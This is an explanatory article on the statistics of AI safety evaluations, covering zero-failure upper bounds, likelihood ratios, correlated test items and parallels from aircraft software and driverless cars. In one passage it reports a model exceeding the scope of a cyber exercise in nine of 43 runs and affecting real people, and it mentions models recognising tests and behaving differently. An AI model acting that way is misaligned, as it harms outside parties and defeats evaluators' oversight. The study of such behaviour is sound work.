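# Diminishing returns to more evaluation data when judging model safety

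## How test results become a judgement that a model is safe

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of tests to learn how often, and in what circumstances, the model does harm. Developers test their models before release, government institutes and outside organisations retest some of them, and the people who decide whether to release them read the results. Much of this work is now automated. One language model can write the test prompts and another can grade the answers, so enlarging a test set from a thousand prompts to ten thousand costs little.

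Returns to testing diminish when each further test removes less uncertainty than the one before it. This happens to some degree in all sampling, but the effect is sharp in safety evaluations because the tests in a large set tend to resemble one another and share the same mistakes. Past some point, another thousand tests add almost no information about the model. Yet someone who sees 10,000 passed tests may well feel more confident that the model is safe than someone who sees 1,000, even if the two sets hold nearly the same information.

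### What evaluators collect

An item is a single prompt, question or scenario used to test a model, whose outcome an evaluator scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes a typical set of items. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the answers that did not help with the harm. These made up 94.67% of its answers (±0.73 percentage points).

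A count like this estimates the harm rate, which is the probability that the model fails on one draw from a stated set of situations, under a stated scoring rule. The 94.67% was measured without any standing instructions. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app, the same model scored 99.53%, so the harm rate dropped from about 5.3% to about 0.5%. The company also graded strictly, marking down answers that discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail; a laxer rule would have produced a lower harm rate from the same answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling. For a release decision, the relevant situations are those in the deployment distribution,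 which is the mix the model will meet in real use.

A red-team transcript records a person or program trying to make the model fail. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms that Anthropic engaged, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's defences against hacking requests and sent more than 6,500 messages. Its testers got no working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions they obtained one with the help of a weaker model. Red-teamers choose each request in response to earlier refusals, so their messages should be counted as a much smaller number of campaigns, or connected attempts, rather than as 6,500 separate items. A failed campaign means little unless the same testers would have succeeded against a weaker model. They can check this by running the campaign on a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous property.

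Behavioural tests put the model to work in a real or simulated setting and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the developer's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A particular weakness of behavioural tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves.

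Most of the evidence comes from developers. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute add evidence when companies give them access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries, but note that the British institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on companies' goodwill. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

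### The safety case

In nuclear power and aviation, developers present their test results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same for the most capable AI systems. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it. The case includes an objective that defines "safe enough", arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a statement of the conditions under which they hold, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. Everyone involved assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

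Evaluation and red-team reports are used as evidence in the argument that a model is safe, along with expert consultations and forecasts of how the system's capabilities may grow. The reports alone cannot show that the model meets the safety objective. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a system poses unacceptable risk if it has a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No set of prompts measures that probability. The argument has to get from the fact that the model refused certain requests to the conclusion that the probability of such a disaster is below the threshold, and a reviewer will find most of the difficulty in the steps between.

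Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) into numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist undetected. The company's alignment assessment, which includes its behavioural tests, is only one of four lines of support for this claim. The others concern experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and the way the company trained the models in question. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

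A reviewer can reject a safety argument however much testing supports it. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, found in the original version of its review that an earlier Anthropic report on the danger of models automating research did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reviewers also do not always see the underlying records. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

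Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also cite engineers who argue that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that AI is ready for safety cases, because companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Numbered claims partly address the first problem. The second is more serious, because even a well-structured argument is weak if it relies on poor measurements.

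### Rates, bounds and likelihood ratios

Most conclusions drawn from test results rest on three statistical ideas, the simplest of which is that a sample estimates a rate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the items of a test set as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of items. The share of failures in the set then estimates the share in the population. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the two, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a failure share p among n independent items. Nine failures in 43 runs give an estimate of 21% with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a 95% range of roughly 9% to 33%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the width of that range would take four times as many runs.

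The formula is misleading when a test finds no failures. In that case p is 0 and the standard error is also 0, so the evaluator appears to know the harm rate exactly. Anthropic's system card has several child-safety scores of 100% with no margin beside them. A result with no failures supports an upper bound, which is the highest harm rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. The 95% bound is the harm rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of finding no failures. For n independent items, it is close to 3/n. Kaur gives exact values for two sizes of test set. If a model has no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used public set AdvBench, the upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%, or one in 701.

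To work out how far a test result should change their mind, a decision-maker needs a likelihood ratio, which a bound does not provide. This ratio is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours safety. Suppose "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and "safe" means half that. An unsafe model would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and a safe one 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began at even odds should therefore lower their probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 44% after 520 passed tests.

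The same clean result, from the same number of tests, is much stronger evidence of safety when the harm is common. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1 in 100 and "safe" again means half that rate, the ratio is about 0.07, and even odds become a 7% probability that the model is unsafe. Kaur argues, against those who would dismiss safety benchmarks altogether, that a clean result can be strong evidence about frequent failures and almost no evidence about rare ones.

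### Uncertainty and confidence

Uncertainty here means the width of the range of harm rates that the evidence allows, while confidence means how sure a decision-maker feels that the model is safe. An evaluator can compute the range from the data and a few assumptions, but the decision-maker's confidence may not reflect it. The "95% confidence" attached to an upper bound is instead a property of the method: if the assumptions hold, evaluators who repeatedly compute such bounds will set them at or above the true harm rate at least 95% of the time.

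*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain a related distinction, between a claim and confidence in that claim. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow and one in 20 such forecasts has been wrong, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the prediction. That figure describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. In a safety case, the forecast is the claim about the model, which may itself contain a probability, and confidence is the degree of belief that the argument supports the claim. A developer can trade the strength of the claim against confidence in it. For example, "the system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence, while "the probability of damage above a certain sum is at most so many percent" is weaker and might deserve more.

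While the tests are few and varied, confidence tends to rise as uncertainty falls, which is reasonable. But when the number of tests grows faster than the information in them, confidence can rise more than it should. For example, an evaluator could double the number of tests by copying every prompt in a clean test set and changing one word in each copy. The model will probably treat each copy as it treated the original, so the range of possible harm rates stays about the same. A board member who reads only the total may still feel more assured. Treating repeated or related evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and experiments have found people doing it even with simple numbers.

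### Three thousand prompts without a failure

The example from here on is an invented laboratory that has written 120 request templates, with gaps for the topic, the tone and the supposed reason for asking. It filled each template in 25 ways, producing 3,000 prompts. The model produced no harmful output on any of them, and the laboratory wants to claim a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). If all 3,000 prompts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.0998%, so the claim narrowly holds.

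With so little room to spare, the laboratory might think of writing more prompts. Three things limit what it would gain:

- Sampling error shrinks slowly: even if all the prompts are independent, the first 3,000 bring the upper bound down from 100% to about 0.1%, and the next 3,000 take off only another 0.05 percentage points.
- The items are correlated, so a new prompt from an old template mostly repeats what its neighbours have already shown.
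- All the items share some errors, and these remain the same size however many items there are.

How strongly the test results support the claim depends on how correlated they are. Each template's 25 prompts form a cluster, a group of items that share a source such as a template, author, topic or base prompt. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by a factor called the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for clusters of m items. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. The laboratory's 3,000 prompts have an effective sample size of 3,000 if ρ = 0, but only 120, the number of templates, if ρ = 1. In the second case, another 3,000 prompts from the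 same templates would not increase it.

A systematic error is one that every item shares, and it can undermine the claim even at ρ = 0. If the program that the laboratory uses to grade outputs passes harmful computer code as harmless, it does so across all 3,000 prompts, and the clean result is partly due to the grader's errors. If none of the templates resembles the long conversations in which real users keep pressing until a model complies, the upper bound of 0.0998% applies only to short requests, and the harm rate in deployment could be many times higher.

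## State the claim and compute how many independent tests it needs

The number of tests a safety claim needs depends on its wording, so an evaluator should write the claim down before collecting results. The calculations here give a minimum because they assume that the items are independent and scored correctly.

### Writing the claim

A claim about a harm rate should specify the harm, the situations, the scoring rule, the highest acceptable rate and the confidence level. The laboratory with the 3,000 clean prompts could write, "On requests we generate from our 120 templates, the model produces output that our grading program marks as harmful less than once per 1,000 requests, at 95% confidence."

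The rate is the hardest part to choose. One way is to work back from how much harm would be tolerable in use. If users send a million such requests a day, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 harmful answers a day, which might be acceptable for rude replies but not for working malware. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers derive the limits for a computer from the risk to the whole system around it. Their best-known example is the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life.

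### The upper bound after a clean result

A model with harm rate p passes a single item with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At a harm rate of 1%, for example, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 items without a failure and a 4.9% chance of getting through 300. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

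When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand named this approximation the rule of three in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With 20 patients, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. The difference hardly matters with about 30 patients or more.

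Eypasch (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. In the published series Eypasch examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. But the upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

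The exact formula requires 2,995 prompts without a failure for a bound below 0.1%, so the laboratory's 3,000 prompts were five more than it needed. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. With one failure, the same claim would have required about 4,740 prompts. At 99% confidence instead of 95%, the claim requires 4,603 prompts without a failure. These figures all assume that the laboratory chose the number of prompts in advance, since a test that stops early needs different formulas.

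The Clopper-Pearson interval generalizes the exact formula to tests with failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language-model outputs and points out that when harm is rare, the lower end of the interval is usually zero. A test with no failures is therefore consistent with any rate of harm from zero to the interval's upper end.

This also means the bound is a poor estimate of the harm rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the upper bound is 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The bound is 12 times that rate, but this doesn't suggest that the new agent is more dangerous, because 167 patients are too few to bring the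 bound near 0.15%.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious input to a later calculation. A newborn screening programme had produced no false positives in about 13,000 tests when one baby tested positive for a rare disorder. The baby's chance of having the disorder was 5.3% using the best estimate of the false-positive rate but 1.8% using the upper bound, which made the disorder seem about a third as likely. A developer could make the same mistake by using an upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate to judge whether an alarm is real.

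Laboratories usually test for many harms at once. If the laboratory had divided its 3,000 prompts evenly among 16 policy areas, a clean result would still give an upper bound of 0.1% for the average across them, but the bound for any one area would be 1.6%. If it then published 16 separate bounds, each at 95% confidence, the chance that all 16 hold could be as low as 44%. Similar problems arise in reliability engineering and safety certification, where engineers monitor many possible failures that have never happened. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) argues for methods that account for the number of bounds. The simplest is to divide the 5% chance of error among the 16 areas, which changes the rule of three to about 5.8/n and nearly doubles the number of prompts needed for each area.

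### How quickly the returns fall

The first 300 clean items lower the upper bound from 100% to about 1%. The next 2,700 lower it to 0.1%, and another 27,000 lower it to 0.01%. The last column of the table shows each drop in the bound divided by the number of items it took.

| Clean items | 95% upper bound | Most harmful answers per million requests | Reduction per added item since the row above |
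|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | – |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 315 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 998 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 100 | 0.03 |

In a test of n items, one more clean item lowers the bound by about 3/n². An item added to a test of 3,000 therefore lowers the bound about a hundredth as much as one added to a test of 300.

Ten times as many items always divide the bound by ten, so the returns do not fall when measured in factors of ten. But each factor of ten requires ten times as many additional items as the one before. Whether they are worth adding depends on the harm. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 prevents at most 900 harmful answers per million requests, which matters little if they are rude replies but a great deal if each is a working cyberattack.

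### How much a clean result should change a decision-maker's mind

To turn a clean result into a change of belief, Kaur compares two harm rates: p_u, the rate of a model that counts as unsafe, and p_s, the rate of one that counts as safe. For n independent items without a failure, the formula is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate in most calculations, because a 50% reduction is the improvement claimed most often in safety reports.

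Suppose the laboratory calls a model unsafe at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and safe at 1 in 2,000. The unsafe model would pass all 3,000 prompts 5% of the time and the safe one 22% of the time. The likelihood ratio for passing them all is therefore 0.22, so someone who started at even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 18%. That is more than three times the 5% that a reader might infer from "95% confidence".

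The figure depends heavily on what "safe" means. If it means failing once in 10,000 requests, the ratio falls to 0.07 and the probability to 6%. An evaluator who reports a likelihood ratio should therefore state both failure rates.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a model that meets the claim. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the harm rate the laboratory's claim allows, yet it would fail at least one of the 3,000 prompts 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, a model needs a harm rate of about 1 in 13,400 or lower. A laboratory that expects occasional failures should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many failures it will allow.

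As a harm gets rarer, the likelihood ratio approaches 1, because safe and unsafe models both pass almost every time. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts and a safe model fails half as often, the unsafe model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 prompts in a test and the safe model has an 86% chance. The ratio is then 0.86, so a pass lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe only to 46%. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the ratio is 0.985. The logarithm of the ratio is approximately −n(p_u − p_s), where n is the number of prompts and p_u and p_s are the failure rates of the unsafe and safe models. A harm that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many prompts to produce the same change in belief.

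Kaur calculates how many independent items a clean test needs to meet several standards. In the table, "false certification" means a model with the unacceptable harm rate passes the whole test. The other rows again assume the safe rate is half the unsafe rate.

| What the clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | Unsafe rate 1 in 1,000 | Unsafe rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
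| Keep the chance of false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The false-certification row uses the same calculation as the 95% upper bound. The laboratory's 3,000 prompts are enough to meet that standard for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, but well short of the number needed to divide the odds by ten.

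For a harm as common as 1 in 100, AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to meet the first three standards. If an unsafe model would produce the harm that often, a laboratory that runs AdvBench without a failure can claim that the odds of its model being safe have risen tenfold. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any in current system cards.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, and finds that if the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. At that rate, however, both results are evidence of safety. The unsafe model would fail about five times on average in 520 prompts and the safe one two or three times, so one failure fits the safe model better. A single failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below roughly 1 in 375. Below about 1 in 750 it carries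 more evidence than a clean result, and at 1 in 10,000 about 26 times as much.

For the rarest harms, evaluators cannot run enough prompts. If 100,000 independent items is the most that anyone can run, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not say that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements. For harms that might be that rare, Kaur recommends that evaluators rely on other evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

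A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers as failures can help, because more frequent failures are easier to measure. The claim then covers borderline answers too, so the evaluator needs a separate argument to connect them to the severe harm. Skilled red-teaming can also give more evidence per trial than a fixed set of prompts.

Kaur chose the harm rates in these calculations without measuring the model under test. Some come from the few published estimates, and Kaur describes the choices as "defensible rather than authoritative". The conclusion that existing test sets are adequate at 1 in 100 and inadequate at 1 in 10,000 does not depend on the exact values. But a laboratory cannot look up its new model's harm rate, so it cannot read the required number of items from the table. It has to decide which rate would be unacceptable and then check whether its test could have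 exposed a model with that rate.

### How the costs of error set the threshold

The 5% in the upper bound is a convention and takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs instead. Releasing the model is the better choice when the probability that it is unsafe, times the cost of releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, times the cost of an unnecessary delay. If L is the first cost divided by the second, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/L after the test. The likelihood ratio of the clean result must then satisfy:

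likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × odds before the test).

A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs a ratio of 0.01 or lower. Based on the last row of the table, the regulator should ask for 915 clean items if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

If a decision-maker starts at even odds that the model is unsafe, a ratio of 0.22 means that the laboratory's clean result justifies release only if an unsafe release would be at most about 4.5 times as bad as a delay. That is a low limit for a model that might write working malware. A decision-maker who already had good reason to think the model safe, and started at odds of 1 to 10 that it was unsafe, could accept an unsafe release being up to about 45 times as bad. So the same 3,000 prompts can be enough for the 95% test and still too few for the release decision.

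People will disagree about the costs and the starting odds, and the rule assumes the harm rate can take only two values. Its advantage over the 5% convention is that a laboratory has to state the costs and odds it used, so a reviewer can recalculate the threshold with different ones.

### Bounding one model's rate and comparing two models

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes far more tests than putting an upper bound on the harm rate of a single model, because chance affects both models' results and the difference between their harm rates may be small.

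The usual standard for a comparison is its power, the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. According to Kaur, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have 80% power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses. Kaur simulated eight widely used test sets and found that none reached 80% power to detect the drop from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench had 23% power, so an evaluator using it would miss this drop about three times in four. The largest set, with 2,100 prompts, had 59% power.

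The laboratory would need about 37,000 prompts per model to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Suppose its previous model had failed on three of 3,000 similar prompts and the new one on none. The laboratory would have little evidence that the new model is safer, because if the two models were equally safe, all three failures would still fall on the older one by chance one time in eight. It can still claim that the new model's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000.

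### The same limit in aircraft software and driverless cars

Software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, the system fails on average once every ten billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years, and test budgets for expensive systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

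Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs. They fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% after six corrections. On that trend, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would have taken 340,000 years of testing.

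The other way was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But confirming that independence requires a test as long as the one they were trying to avoid. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

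Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A developer can test a language model quickly by running thousands of copies at once, but a popular model also receives a great many requests, and the size of the test has to grow with them. To show with 95% confidence that a model will fail less than once, on average, in N requests, a developer needs about 3N independent tests without a failure. If the model answers ten million requests a day and the developer wants to expect less than one disaster in ten years, the test needs about 110 billion independent items.

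Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run without a failure, and found a 50% chance that it will run for at least as long again. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify 50% confidence that the program will survive the next thousand. For the same confidence in a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure. They thought better statistics would not help much because the problem is "the paucity of evidence".

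They also found diminishing returns in the debugging of a real command-and-control system. After 40 failures and corrections, the total testing time was 22 times the program's expected time to its next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. This happens because frequent faults show up early, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. Programmers also can't assume that each correction works, since a bad one may introduce a worse fault. A developer who retrains a model after every failed prompt has the same problem, and the clean results from before the retraining came from a different model.

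Regulators responded in different ways. British nuclear industry guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times a plant needed it, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Aircraft software certification guidelines set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence, and called for good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of showing that the software meets the original requirement.

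*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND Corporation, applies the same formula as for the clean prompts to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

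More frequent accidents are much easier to test for. American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For the same 100 cars, about two months of driving without an injury would be enough to show that they match the injury rate, and about one month without a crash would be enough for the crash rate. It would take much more driving, 11 billion miles or about 500 years, to show with 80% power that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. That figure is optimistic because it treats the human death rate as known and constant, although the rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

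Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone. They recommended simulations, tests of selected scenarios, small pilot programmes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. They still expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale.

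## Work out how many independent tests the test set contains

The laboratory calculated its bound of 0.0998% as if its 3,000 clean prompts were independent tests, but prompts from the same template tend to have the same outcome. The effective number of independent tests depends on how strongly outcomes agree within a template and on which requests the laboratory wants to describe.

### The test set itself or requests in general

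*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The same distinction applies to harm rates.

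For a fixed set of prompts, similarity between the prompts doesn't affect the upper bound on the average harm rate. Suppose the model has some probability of failing on each prompt, and chance affects each answer independently. The probability of no failures is then the product of the 3,000 probabilities of passing. If the average harm rate is p, this product is at most (1 − p)^3000, however unevenly the risk is spread across the prompts. So 0.0998% is a valid upper bound for these 3,000 prompts. It is also valid for the laboratory's claim, as worded, about requests generated from its 120 templates, as long as the laboratory filled in the templates at random.

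But users won't keep to those templates. If the laboratory wants to make a claim about requests of this general kind, its templates are only a sample, and the margin of error has to allow for the chance that the model fails on one nobody wrote.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three public question sets. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the margins for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in generalized accuracy. The usual margin, based on the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is too wide for the fixed questions. It is valid for the wider population of questions if the test questions are drawn independently from that population, but the laboratory's prompts are not.

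### The variance of correlated outcomes

Score each prompt 1 if the model fails and 0 if it passes. With a harm rate of p, each score has variance p(1 − p). Two prompts from the same template have covariance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. The number of failures among m prompts from one template has a variance equal to the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m·p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)·ρp(1 − p) = m·p(1 − p)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

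The expression in square brackets is the design effect. If the templates are independent, their variances add, so the same design effect applies to the whole test. The effective sample size is then the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

The correlation arises because some templates make the model fail more often than others. If all templates had the same failure rate, one prompt's outcome would not help predict another's. The correlation ρ equals the variance of the templates' failure rates divided by p(1 − p).

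A single template with m prompts is worth m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent prompts. As m grows, this rises toward a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is ten when ρ = 0.1. At that ρ, nine prompts are worth five independent ones, 25 are worth 7.4, and 50 are worth 8.5. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers from one language model and finds that, at ρ = 0.1, the tenth answer adds about a quarter as much as an independent one, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

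When templates differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared template sizes divided by n, which gives large templates more weight. Suppose ten templates had supplied 150 prompts each and the other 110 had shared the remaining 1,500. The ordinary average would still be 25 prompts per template, but at ρ = 0.1 the effective sample size would be only about 330.

### Clustered standard errors

When a test has some failures, an evaluator can measure its precision without first estimating ρ by using clustered standard errors, which Miller brought to language model evaluation from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each item's score, adds up the differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of items.

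Suppose the laboratory also ran its 3,000 prompts on a version of the model that had not finished safety training, and this version failed 60 times. Its harm rate is 2%, with an ordinary standard error of 0.26 percentage points. But the 60 failures came from just 20 templates: five templates had five failures each, five had four, five had two and five had one.

The templates average 0.5 failures each. A template with five failures adds (5 − 0.5)² = 20.25 to the sum of squares, and one with none adds 0.25. The sum over all 120 templates is 200, so the clustered standard error is √200/3,000, or 0.47 percentage points. This widens the 95% range from 1.5–2.5% to 1.1–2.9%. The clustered variance is 3.4 times the ordinary variance, so with 25 prompts per template, ρ is 0.1.

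Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. Squaring the ratio of the two gives the design effect, which determines the effective sample size in the last column.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
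| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to about a third as many independent questions. Miller recommends that evaluators publish the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, and argues that the margins of error Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

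For a clean result, the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one, so it doesn't help.

### Choosing the clusters

Miller's formula assumes that the clusters are independent, so evaluators should put all items that share a source likely to affect the outcome in the same cluster. A paraphrase or translation belongs with its original, and items made from the same template belong together.

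Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. Miller calculates that when the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, taking two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and taking four reduces it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In the terms used above, ρ is 1/3, and repeated answers to one question count as at most three independent answers.

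Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 contains an early example of a safety result that mixed the two units, prompts and answers. Kaur notes that Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that the model had responded more harmfully than a standard refusal in four cases. Four prompts out of 328 give a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response.

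But users receive individual answers, and the card does not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card mentions that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, which describes intra-cluster correlation in words. Kaur points out that Anthropic could have solved the problem just by stating the unit of analysis and either ρ or the effective sample size.

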